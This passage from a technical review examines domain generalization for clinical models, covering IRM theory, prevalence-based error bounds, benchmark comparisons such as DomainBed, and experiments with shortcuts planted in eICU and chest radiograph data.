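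### Networks that are invariant only near the training hospitals

Rosenfeld and colleagues find a different problem when the features and the network are nonlinear. They construct a model that behaves like the invariant predictor in a region around each training hospital's typical shortcut values, and like ERM everywhere else. Nearly all training patients fall inside those regions, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. With 100 shortcut features and a moderate region size, the model differs from the invariant predictor on at most about four training patients in a million.

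At a new hospital where the shortcut values are sufficiently different, nearly all patients fall outside the regions, and the model predicts the same as ERM for them. If the shortcuts are also strongly reversed there, the model is wrong for almost all patients.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that ordinary network training would find it. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction becomes easier when the environments hardly overlap, because the model can memorize which environment it is in. Radiographs come close to that condition, since networks can identify their source almost perfectly.

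Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training hospitals covered the full range of possible shortcut values, ERM or GroupDRO could be expected to do as well as IRM. This leaves a fairly narrow range of cases where invariance methods can help. The hospitals have to differ enough to show that the shortcut is unreliable, but not so much that ERM stops relying on it when trained on their pooled data.

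### A penalty that increases reliance on the marker

Kamath and colleagues describe a failure that doesn't depend on having many shortcuts. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the finding now agrees with the label in 90% of cases at every hospital, while the marker agrees in 80% at A, 75% at B and 10% at the new hospital. The label is +1 for disease and −1 for health, the model outputs a score, and the loss is half the squared error.

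They compare ERM with exact IRM and with a rescaling version that requires only that IRMv1's penalty be exactly zero. IRMv1 approaches the rescaling version as its penalty weight grows.

| Method | Score when finding and marker are both positive | Score when only the finding is positive | Loss at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

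Exact IRM ignores the marker, but the rescaling version relies on it more than ERM does. The rescaling test gives one equation per hospital, and in this example the equations have four symmetrical solutions. One gives everyone a score of zero, one uses only the finding, and two mix the finding with the marker. The method selects one of the mixtures because it has the lowest training loss of the four. Adding training hospitals would not help as long as the marker agreed with the label in more than 72% of cases at each one. A larger penalty weight makes the problem worse.

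The practical damage is smaller than the losses suggest. ERM and the rescaling version rank patients in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.83 at the new hospital, compared with 0.90 for the finding alone, and a benchmark that reported only AUROC would show a tie. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did not help, but it also did not do the harm that the exact calculation predicts.

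Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance across training environments carries over to new ones. They show that with exact IRM, almost any two training environments are enough if there are finitely many possible inputs and all environments belong to one family whose probabilities vary analytically, a strong form of smoothness. If the probabilities vary only continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Nothing guarantees that a hospital with a new scanner or labelling rule belongs to the same smooth family as the training hospitals.

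### How many patients are needed

The theorems assume unlimited data, so they ignore sampling error, and exact invariance is very sensitive to it. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the finding agrees with the label in 75% of cases at each of three hospitals, while the marker agrees in 90%, 80% and 70%. Both versions of IRM correctly drop the marker. Kamath and colleagues then shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After the shift, the rescaling version gave every patient a score of zero, because no useful score satisfied all three equations exactly. With 7,500 patients per hospital, a 75% rate has a standard error of half a percentage point.

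Developers can avoid this collapse by allowing small violations, as IRMv1 does with a moderate penalty weight. Ahuja and colleagues analyze a version that accepts a total squared violation of up to ε. Under their assumptions, the number of examples sufficient to approximate the invariant predictor grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples that number. Their guarantee for polynomial models also needs a number of environments that grows as nᵖ, where n is the number of input variables and p is the polynomial's degree. With 100 variables and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 hospitals.

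These numbers are enough for a guarantee, but much smaller ones may work. Ahuja and colleagues trained on two environments with 1,000 to 60,000 images, and IRM beat ERM on all three versions of Colored MNIST in which the theory favors it. However, where color and label shared a hidden cause, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

### What differences in prevalence cost

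Rosenfeld and colleagues' model also assumes that the disease is equally common at every hospital. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, pneumonia labels are positive for 7.37% of images in MIMIC-CXR and 2.45% in CheXpert. If a finding is present in 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones in both datasets, a patient with the finding has a 19% chance of pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and a 7% chance in CheXpert. The best prediction from the finding differs between the datasets, so IRM's condition would reject the finding even though the disease looks the same in both.

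Unequal prevalence also hurts methods that match representations, as the previous section showed, and two theorems give lower limits on the resulting error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that if two domains have different label shares, the sum of their errors has a lower limit when their representations match perfectly. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a simpler and tighter limit in work on fairness between groups of people. If a classifier flags the same share of cases in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

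The proof takes only a few steps. If a hospital has prevalence p and the classifier flags a share s of its patients, at least |p − s| of them must be misclassified. A matched representation forces s to be the same at both hospitals, so the errors satisfy

error at MIMIC-CXR + error at CheXpert ≥ |7.37% − s| + |2.45% − s| ≥ 4.92 percentage points.

An error of 4.92 points is large for labels this rare. A classifier that never flags anyone also satisfies the matching condition, and its errors total only 9.82 points. A classifier that flags 2.45% of images at both sources misses at least two thirds of the pneumonia cases in MIMIC-CXR. If it flags 7.37% at both, at least two thirds of its alarms in CheXpert are false. For the same figures, Zhao and colleagues' 2019 theorem gives a limit of only about half a percentage point.

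If matching is only approximate, the lower limit on the summed errors falls by the difference between the two flagged shares. A classifier that flags 5% at one source and 3% at the other has errors totaling at least 2.92 points. A small penalty weight may therefore add little error, but it also removes less hospital information.

The limit applies to decisions made with a threshold and does not bound AUROC. Suppose a model scores each patient by their percentile of risk within their own hospital and ranks everyone correctly. The scores then have the same distribution at both source hospitals, and AUROC is 1 at each. Yet no single threshold separates sick from healthy patients at both, because the sick are the top 7.37% at one and the top 2.45% at the other. The prevalence argument therefore can't by itself explain why a matching method has a lower AUROC than ERM. It also applies only to the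 sources that the method matches, so it doesn't directly limit the error at an unseen third hospital.

Equal prevalence doesn't make matching safe either. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains, each with half its cases positive, where one rule classifies every case correctly. A transformation aligns the two distributions perfectly but places the positives of one domain on top of the negatives of the other. For any classifier trained on the aligned representation, the error rates on the two domains add up to 100%. If both domains were training hospitals, their labels would reveal the mistake, but an unseen hospital provides no labels.

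*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching algorithms "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ" and instead matches distributions within each label.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent results conflict on whether adding hospitals helps. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyzes a method that matches representations within each label. Each added domain brings new constraints, and if the method enforces them exactly, they can reduce the information the representation carries about the label but cannot increase it.

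This seems to contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues' result that removing shortcuts requires more hospitals. But their theory assumes that some features are stable at every hospital, however many there are. If severity and case mix vary between hospitals, adding one can make the trained model discard a useful medical sign along with a shortcut, which leaves the representation more invariant but less informative.

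*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) drops strict invariance. It assumes that the best classifier changes smoothly with a domain's "style" (the features whose distribution varies between domains) and uses this assumption to bound the extra error at the target. More sources reduce the error, but only if the smallest source has enough data to estimate its style reliably. A large collection of very small hospitals could therefore be less useful than its number of sites suggests.

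Zhu and colleagues try to separate medical evidence from the effects of enrolment. Their theory requires at least three source cohorts that differ in whom they enrol, but Zhang and colleagues' radiograph benchmark has only two training sources. The theory also assumes that every cohort uses the same scanners, tests and labelling procedures, and its setting includes unlabelled data from the target.

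Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, make a much weaker assumption, that some classifier in the chosen class has a reasonably low error, such as 30%, in every domain. The learner sees a random sample of domains and must find a classifier that works in nearly all the others. For a fixed failure rate and confidence level, the number of domains needed grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. Far fewer domains can suffice if they resemble one another. Their method is a worst-domain version of ERM, similar to GroupDRO, and has no invariance penalty.

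Even this guarantee is weak for a model trained at two or three hospitals. A model that fails at one hospital in ten would still succeed at both hospitals in a random pair 81% of the time. The public radiograph datasets are also not a random sample of hospitals, since they come from the few large institutions that chose to release their data.

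## Gains reported by method papers and what happens under equal tuning

Papers that introduce a domain generalization method usually report that it beats ordinary training. These results are evidence, but the researchers who propose a method also choose the datasets, tune the competing methods and decide what counts as a new domain. In medical papers, the new domain may be new patients, patients with different insurance, a later period or another hospital. Only the last tests a model at a held-out hospital. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave nine algorithms the same tuning effort in 2020, none beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than one percentage point on average.

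### Randomizing the style of chest radiographs

Zunaed, Haque and Hasan (2024), in *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model*, trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested them on three datasets from other institutions: BRAX from Brazil, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and ChestX-ray14 from NIH. During training, their method alters the style of each radiograph and penalizes the network if its features or predictions change. It does not use the names of the hospitals. One alteration resets the image's mean and standard deviation to random values. Another, inside the network, gives one image's feature map the style of another's. The idea is that scanners and processing software affect style, while changing the style leaves signs of disease intact.

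The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100. The last two rows are oracle models.

| Method and training data | BRAX | ChestX-ray14 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | 73.08 | 81.12 | 84.75 |
| Best competing method, same data | 75.56 | 82.07 | 87.57 |
| Zunaed and colleagues' method, same data | 77.32 | 82.63 | 88.38 |
| Base model, test dataset | 78.02 | 84.60 | 93.09 |
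| Zunaed and colleagues' method, test dataset | 83.31 | 85.39 | 95.15 |

The method beat its best competitor by 1.76, 0.56 and 0.81 points, all statistically significant in paired tests across five training folds. However, any two folds share three quarters of their training data, so the five results are far from independent. The tests also can't show whether the gain would recur at a fourth institution.

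The gains over the base model are larger, at 4.24, 1.51 and 3.63 points, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on changing hospitals. When both models were trained on BRAX itself, the new method led by 5.29 points, more than when BRAX was held out. On the other two datasets, slightly more than half of the gain also appeared without a change of hospital. The method seems to be a better way to train a radiograph classifier in general, with some additional benefit at two of the three outside institutions.

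Adding a second training source did not always help. With MIMIC-CXR alone, the method scored 89.55 on VinDr-CXR, higher than with CheXpert added.

### New patients, later years and new hospitals

For health records, Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *ManyDG*, treat every patient as a separate domain. Their network computes a feature vector v for each sample and then a second vector z, which should capture whatever is peculiar to the patient. To train z, a decoder has to reconstruct the features of one sample from its label and the z of another sample from the same patient. The classifier receives only the part of v at right angles to z,

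v − (⟨v, z⟩ / ‖z‖²) z,

where ⟨v, z⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors.

Yang and colleagues tested ManyDG on four tasks, including predicting readmission to intensive care in eICU, a database of 208 American hospitals. On that task, ManyDG reached an AUPRC of 0.726, compared with 0.704 for the base model and 0.717 for IRM. But they split the data at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The test patients were new, but most of their hospitals had presumably contributed training patients too, so the result doesn't show how well ManyDG works at new hospitals.

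In *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained on eICU hospitals in the Northeast, South and West and tested on held-out hospitals in the Midwest. Their method, SLDG, groups patients by similarity, separately for each type of record (such as diagnoses or medications), trains a classifier for each group, and combines the classifiers' predictions. Because SLDG lets the relation between evidence and outcome differ from group to group, it is not an invariance method.

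For readmission, the base model's AUROC in the Midwest was 0.510, barely above chance, while SLDG reached 0.623 and an oracle model 0.677. The gap was much smaller for deaths, with AUROCs of 0.803, 0.824 and 0.839 in the same order. Wu and colleagues chose the Midwest because a pilot study showed the largest performance gap there, so the gain in a typical region may be smaller. Their other test, on MIMIC-IV, held out later years at a single Boston hospital.

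The readmission result may reflect shortcut learning. Readmission rates in the training regions were 11%, 17% and 29%, so features that identify the region would have helped a model during training. But DANN, which tries to remove those features, reached only 0.538. Either it failed to remove them or something else, such as different readmission policies, caused most of the drop.

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UdonCare, a method that groups patients using a standard hierarchy of diseases. It chooses how finely to divide each branch, so it might keep all heart failure together but separate the forms of rheumatic fever. It then removes group-specific features by the same kind of projection as ManyDG. The largest reported gain, a 12.8% relative improvement in AUPRC, came from predicting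 deaths among privately insured patients after training on patients with Medicare or Medicaid, all in one hospital's database. When Hu and colleagues held out the Midwestern eICU hospitals, AUPRC for readmission improved by 4.8%, from 0.175 for ManyDG to 0.184.

That experiment also repeats much of Wu and colleagues' comparison, and the ranking changes. The table gives AUROC for readmission in the held-out Midwest.

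| Method | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| DANN | 0.538 | 0.543 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.583 |
| ManyDG | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| UdonCare | not tested | 0.621 |
| Oracle model | 0.677 | 0.693 |

SLDG led ManyDG by 7.4 points in its own paper but trailed it by 0.7 points in the next, where the gain from IRM was more than twice as large. The inputs may explain part of this, because Hu and colleagues used only diagnosis and treatment codes, which left SLDG with fewer types of record to group patients by. In both papers, ordinary training did badly here, several methods did better, and the new method came first. The results differ on which of the older methods is the best choice.

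### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, to compare algorithms under identical conditions. Its seven image datasets include photographs, drawings, wildlife camera pictures and two sets of altered handwritten digits, but no medical images. For every algorithm and held-out domain, the researchers trained a network with each of 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

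DomainBed then compares three rules for choosing among the 20 networks. In hospital terms, *training-domain validation* sets aside some patients from each training hospital and chooses the model that does best on all of them together. This assumes that the new hospital resembles the training hospitals. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains a model without one of the training hospitals, tests it there, and repeats this for each training hospital. It then chooses the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training hospitals. This assumes that the training hospitals and the new one come from a common population of hospitals.

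*Test-domain validation* means choosing the model that does best on labelled data from the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, because a developer has no labelled data from a new hospital. They include it to show what better selection might achieve, and they allow only one evaluation on that data per combination of settings.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets, followed by accuracy on Colored MNIST alone.

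| Algorithm | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 / 52.0 | 63.8 / 34.2 | 68.9 / 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 / 51.8 | 62.9 / 36.3 | 69.2 / 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 / 52.0 | 61.8 / 32.2 | 68.4 / 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 / 51.7 | 63.9 / 29.9 | 69.1 / 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 / 51.8 | 64.7 / 42.6 | 69.4 / 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 / 51.5 | 61.2 / 29.0 | 68.2 / 58.3 |

With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. Switching to test-domain validation made a larger difference than switching between those two algorithms, raising ERM's average by 1.9 points and its score on the wildlife pictures by 5.5 points. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain but ERM on the training domains could therefore have reported a 2.2-point gain for IRM. When both were tuned the same way, IRM was 1.0 point behind ERM with training-domain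 validation and 0.3 points ahead with test-domain validation.

### Why Colored MNIST depends on test data

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation. These scores average three tests, each holding out a different environment, so they are not comparable with the earlier results for the reversed environment alone. Both were obtained by selecting from the same 20 training runs, so some runs produced networks that relied much less on color. Training-domain validation excluded those networks because color improves accuracy on the training environments.

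Results were even worse with leave-one-domain-out validation, where every algorithm scored below the 50% expected from guessing. There are only three environments, so each trial run trains on just one, which is the same problem as in the two-hospital example.

Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's small lead in the overall average under test-domain validation. Without that dataset, ERM averages about 70.7% and IRM about 69.0%. IRM worked as intended on Colored MNIST, the one dataset built around a shortcut, but only when test labels were used to choose the network, and it mostly lost accuracy on the other datasets.

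### Gains without better invariance

A weakly tuned baseline can make a new method look good. In DomainBed, ERM beat the best previously published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, plus more training images on one dataset. They note that the same techniques might also improve some competing methods, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

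Some of the medical baselines may have been weak too. According to its appendix, *ManyDG* used mostly default values for the settings specific to competing methods, although other combinations made no significant difference on validation data. Wu and colleagues list IRM as a method that doesn't need domain labels, but IRM computes its penalty separately for each domain. If they pooled the data into a single domain, IRM had no differences between regions to penalize.

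Stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) can also produce a gain. The base model of Zunaed and colleagues used only flips and random crops. They then added just the random mean and standard deviation, which on a grayscale radiograph amounts to changing brightness and contrast. The score on BRAX rose from 73.08 to 76.13, which is 3.05 of the 4.24 points gained by the full method. This gain may be real, because the change teaches the network to ignore something that varies between hospitals. But ordinary training can use the same augmentation, so a fair comparison would include it in the baseline.

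Pretraining is a less obvious source of gains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested networks pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, accuracy was 67.9% when they retrained only the last layer and 65.5% when they retrained the whole network. The accuracy on "unseen" domains therefore came largely from ImageNet rather than the training domains. On hand-drawn sketches, which look much less like photographs, retraining the whole network gave 77.1%, compared with 45.9% for retraining only the last layer.

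Yu and colleagues then switched to networks pretrained on images without labels, and some gains disappeared. Fishr had been 0.6 points ahead of ERM on the old leaderboard but did not beat it on either of the new ones. Radiographs look very different from ImageNet photographs, so the leak from pretraining is probably small for them. The risk is greater for a network pretrained on public radiographs if those include images from the held-out hospital.

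Developers can also use test-site scores to choose a method's design without meaning to. Zunaed and colleagues compared versions of their method on the three outside datasets, and their final version had the best score on all three in every comparison. These comparisons don't establish that the scores guided the design, and using a single version for three datasets leaves less room for such tuning. Still, the margins are small enough that it could matter. Applying the feature-level alteration one stage earlier or later in the network would have reduced their lead over the best competitor on ChestX-ray14 from 0.56 points to 0.27.

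On two large datasets of photographs and drawings, Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings by accuracy on a single test domain raised the score by 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the group of domains. This gain shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains. A medical benchmark could reduce the gain in the same way by requiring one model to be used for several held-out hospitals.

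If the same hospitals appear in training and testing, as they presumably do in the eICU test of Yang and colleagues, a method can improve its score by making better use of hospital-specific shortcuts, which domain generalization is meant to avoid.

Differences between training runs can also produce an apparent gain. Yu and colleagues left the wildlife pictures out of their new leaderboards because results on them varied so much from run to run. Wu and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the test patients 1,000 times, which measures how much the score depends on the choice of test patients but not how much it would change if they retrained the network. Their significance tests may also be misleading. If the tests treated the 1,000 resampled scores as independent observations, a difference of 0.001 would have counted as significant, given the reported standard deviation of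 0.01.

### When an equal budget is unfair

Giving every algorithm the same number of trials favors those with fewer settings to tune. ERM has few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, while other methods add a penalty weight and sometimes more. Suppose one random draw in five gives good values for the shared settings. In 20 trials, ERM has a 99% chance of at least one good draw, while a method that also needs a penalty weight from the right fifth of its range has only a 56% chance. With the 10 trials that Yu and colleagues used, the chances are 89% and about 33%.

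The range of the search matters as much as the number of trials, because a method that barely trains has not been tested fairly. Yu and colleagues had to lower the range for MMD's penalty weights from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because its training loss did not fall otherwise. MMD had ranked last of ten algorithms on the old leaderboard, partly because its accuracy on the largest dataset was 23.4%. On the first new leaderboard, it scored 39.3% on that dataset and ranked fifth overall. The pretraining had also changed, so the new range may not account for all of the improvement.

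This objection is reasonable for methods that did badly in DomainBed, but it doesn't explain the tie on Colored MNIST. There, 20 trials were enough to find a good IRM network, but the selection rule failed to choose it, so more trials would not have solved the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reasonably conclude that an algorithm without a way to choose its settings is incomplete, and that its inventors should supply one.

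### Larger networks and the methods that still beat ERM

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, pretrained without labels. ERM averaged 71.8% over five datasets with the transformer and 65.7% with the older type of network, also pretrained without labels. This 6.1-point difference is larger than any algorithm's gain over ERM on either network. With the transformer, eight of the ten algorithms, including ERM, IRM, CORAL, Fishr and GroupDRO, scored between 71.2% and 72.0%.

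SWAD was the exception, coming first on every leaderboard and beating ERM by 3.3 points with the older network and 2.0 with the transformer. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps, which favors solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. It has no invariance penalty and does not compare domains, so the most dependable improvement in these tests came from a better way to train on pooled data.

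CORAL, which does compare domains, beat ERM by 2.1 points with the older network, mostly because of a 5.3-point gain on Office-Home. With the transformer, its lead was 0.1 points. The gain on the older network is unlikely to be a tuning artifact, since both methods were tuned with the same budget and without test data. But the gain is across visual styles, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain probably changes how the images look without changing how they relate to the labels. Most of DomainBed therefore resembles a change of scanner more than a shortcut that stops predicting the label.

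## Experiments with shortcuts planted in clinical data

A planted shortcut is one that experimenters add to the data. They know how well it predicts the outcome at each hospital and can reverse that relationship at the test hospital, so they know what caused a drop in the score there. Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in intensive care records and chest radiographs and compared ordinary training (ERM) with seven domain generalization algorithms. When the shortcut was very strong, some algorithms relied on it a little less than ERM did but still ranked patients worse than chance. Choosing the model on data where the shortcut had no predictive value helped much more than changing the algorithm.

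The intensive care task is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. Of the 30,680 eligible patients in eICU, 11.5% died. This account follows the paper's tables, in which the training regions are the Midwest, West and Northeast and the test region is the South. The paper's text lists the South as both a training region and the test region. A separate validation region consists of 1,846 patients from 25 hospitals whose location is not recorded in the database.

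For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings and kept the model with the highest AUROC, measured either on validation patients from the training regions or in the validation region. Neither selection method uses data from the South. They repeated the whole search five times, and the scores below are averages over those repeats.

### A corrupted copy of the outcome

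The simplest planted shortcut is an extra yes-or-no feature in each patient's record. The experimenters copy the outcome into this feature, then flip it with a probability that depends on the region. They flip it 90% of the time in the South and half the time in the validation region, where it therefore carries no information about the outcome. In the three training regions, the flip probabilities are β − 0.1, β and β + 0.1, which are 0%, 10% and 20% when β = 0.1.

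The table gives AUROC in the South. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the seven other algorithms.

| Flip probabilities in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | Best alternative, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation region | Best alternative, chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
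| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

Without the planted feature, ERM scores 0.879 or 0.871, depending on the selection rule. With the strongest shortcut and selection on the training regions, its score falls to 0.305, compared with 0.400 for IGA and 0.399 for risk variance penalization (RVP), the close variant of VREx. Both gains over ERM exceed the standard deviation between repeats, which is at most 0.057 for the three methods. But all three scores are below chance, so none of these models would be useful in the South.

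Zhang and colleagues overstate ERM's dependence on the shortcut when they call it "completely reliant" in such cases. A model that used only the planted feature would score 0.10 in the South, because the feature agrees with the outcome in 10% of cases there. A model that combined the feature with the clinical evidence optimally for a 10% flip rate would score roughly 0.35, if the clinical risk scores of patients who die and patients who survive follow bell curves of equal width. ERM therefore performed about as expected for a model that fits the training regions well.

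An oracle model trained only on the South scored 0.963 because it learned the reversed shortcut there. It would fail wherever the shortcut was not reversed, so ERM's score without the feature is a better target. A second oracle, trained with ERM on all the regions, scored 0.767. Adding data from the South therefore improved ERM's score far more than any of the algorithms did, though a developer would not have such data from the test region.

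The conditions were otherwise favorable to invariance methods. There were three training regions, more than the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires for a single shortcut feature. Matching methods could also detect this shortcut, unlike the marker in the two-hospital example, which was equally common at both hospitals. Only about one patient in nine dies, so flipping the feature more often makes it more common. At the overall death rate, about 11%, 19% and 27% of patients in the three regions would have it. Even so, IRM scored only 0.347 and CORAL 0.359 when the researchers selected models on the training regions. The selection rule is a likely reason, as it was on Colored MNIST.

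With flip probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%, the feature has no predictive value on average. ERM makes little use of it, and all eight algorithms score between 0.845 and 0.872.

### Noise added to body weight

The next shortcut alters a measurement that the records already contain. Zhang and colleagues replaced each patient's admission weight x with

x′ = x + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean λₑy and standard deviation 0.5.

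Here y is +1 for a patient who dies and −1 for one who survives, and λₑ sets the strength of the link in region e. A positive λ makes patients who die appear heavier. The researchers compare this to a setting where sicker patients have more extreme values of some measurement in certain hospitals. They set λ to −1 in the South, 0 in the validation region, and β − δ, β and β + δ in the training regions. The text lists δ as 0.1 and 0.5, but the results table uses 0.5 and 1.0.

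| λ in the training regions | ERM, chosen on training regions | Best alternative, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation region | Best alternative, chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) | 0.446 | 0.596 (IGA) |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.561 | 0.669 (RVP) |
| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) | 0.492 | 0.513 (IGA) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) | 0.506 | 0.546 (IGA) |

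These shortcuts are extreme. If the experimenters first scaled weight to a standard deviation of 1, the altered weight alone would predict death with an AUROC of about 0.90 in a region where λ is 1 and 0.99 where λ is 2, levels that few real measurements reach.

Making the training regions more varied, by raising δ from 0.5 to 1.0, improved most results. When models were chosen on the training regions, all eight algorithms improved, by 0.14 to 0.24 with an average λ of 1 and by 0.04 to 0.08 with an average λ of 2. When models were chosen on the validation region, all eight again improved with an average λ of 1. With an average λ of 2, five improved and three got worse, and the scores varied widely between repeats.

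Zhang and colleagues suggest that greater variety makes the shortcut easier to detect, because relying on it then raises the training loss more. But ERM, which does not compare regions, gained 0.168 at an average λ of 1. With δ = 1.0, one training region has no link between the added noise and death. If the regions are in the order of the paper's tables, that region is the Midwest, which supplies 61% of the training patients. ERM would then be less likely to learn the shortcut, even without an invariance penalty.

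In the same setting, RVP led ERM by 0.099, about three times the standard deviation between repeats. This is the clearest advantage for any algorithm in the two experiments. When the shortcut was stronger still, at an average λ of 2, the best alternative to ERM led by at most 0.037. Zhang and colleagues say that improvements become significant only when the shortcut is extreme, but the gain seems to depend on variety between the regions as well as on the shortcut's strength.

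### Validation data mattered more than the algorithm

With the strongest corrupted label, choosing the model on the validation region instead of the training regions raised ERM's AUROC by 0.373, from 0.305 to 0.678. Keeping the original selection rule and switching from ERM to the best alternative raised it by only 0.095. In the two settings with the strongest noise, the new selection rule added 0.283 and 0.262 to ERM's AUROC, while the best alternative beat ERM by 0.025 and 0.037. These leads somewhat overstate the best alternative's advantage, because the highest of seven noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

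After selection on the validation region, IRM scored 0.733 and ERM scored 0.678. The difference of 0.055 is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score, 0.087.

ERM has no penalty weight to tune, but the search also varied the learning rate, and the selection rule can determine when training stops. Some of the resulting networks presumably relied less on the shortcut. The large standard deviations, up to 0.181 for ERM in the noise experiments, suggest that a search of only ten combinations did not always find a good one.

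With weaker shortcuts, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the selection rule. At flip probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, changing the selection rule moved ERM's score by 0.003, while the best alternative algorithm beat ERM by 0.032 under the original rule. In the noise setting where RVP did best, the corresponding figures were 0.005 and 0.099. Better validation data therefore appears to help mainly when the shortcut is strong enough to push ERM well below chance.

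The validation region was also unusually well suited to choosing between models, because the experimenters had made the shortcut useless there. A developer who sets aside a real hospital for validation cannot know whether shortcuts are weaker there than in the training hospitals. If the hospital uses the same side markers and positioning, validation there will again favor models that rely on them.

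The validation data also needs enough patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers when such cases were very rare in both the training and the validation data, and found that this made model selection and tuning unreliable. Zhang and colleagues did not have this problem because the corrupted label was wrong for about half the patients in their validation region.

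### Linking sex to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues also created a shortcut by changing which patients were in the data. They set target rates of death or pneumonia for men and for women at each source, then dropped patients at random until the data matched those rates. In their experiment with unequal pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues used resampling to tie disease to the hospital rather than to sex.

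| Source | Use | Men with the outcome | Women with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 80% | 5% |
| West | Training | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast | Training | 60% | 15% |
| Location not recorded | Validation | 30% | 30% |
| South | Test | 10% | 50% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | 20% | 2% |
| CheXpert | Training | 10% | 3% |
| NIH | Validation | 7% | 4% |
| PadChest | Test | 5% | 5% |

The outcome is death in the five intensive care rows and pneumonia in the four radiograph rows. The link between sex and the outcome reverses in the South but disappears in PadChest. This method also discards much of the data. If the original pneumonia rate in MIMIC-CXR was similar for both sexes, the experimenters had to drop about two thirds of the men's images without pneumonia to reach a rate of 20% among men.

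In one version the model does not receive the patient's sex but can infer it from other data, and in the other, sex is an input. When models were selected on the training regions, ERM scored 0.766 in the South with sex hidden, and the alternatives scored 0.750 to 0.782. With sex as an input, ERM fell to 0.652 and the alternatives scored 0.618 to 0.657.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that giving a model the patient's sex worsens its performance. But on radiographs, ERM scored slightly higher with this information (0.669 versus 0.640), a difference within the variation between repeats. Networks can recognize sex from a chest radiograph, so providing it probably adds little information.

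The researchers also measured fairness by setting each model's alarm threshold to maximize F1 and comparing the share of true cases it flagged among men and among women. In the South, when sex was hidden, the share of deaths ERM flagged was 25 percentage points higher among men than among women. With sex as an input, the gap was 53 points. These models missed a larger share of the deaths among women, even though the resampling had made women there five times as likely to die as men.

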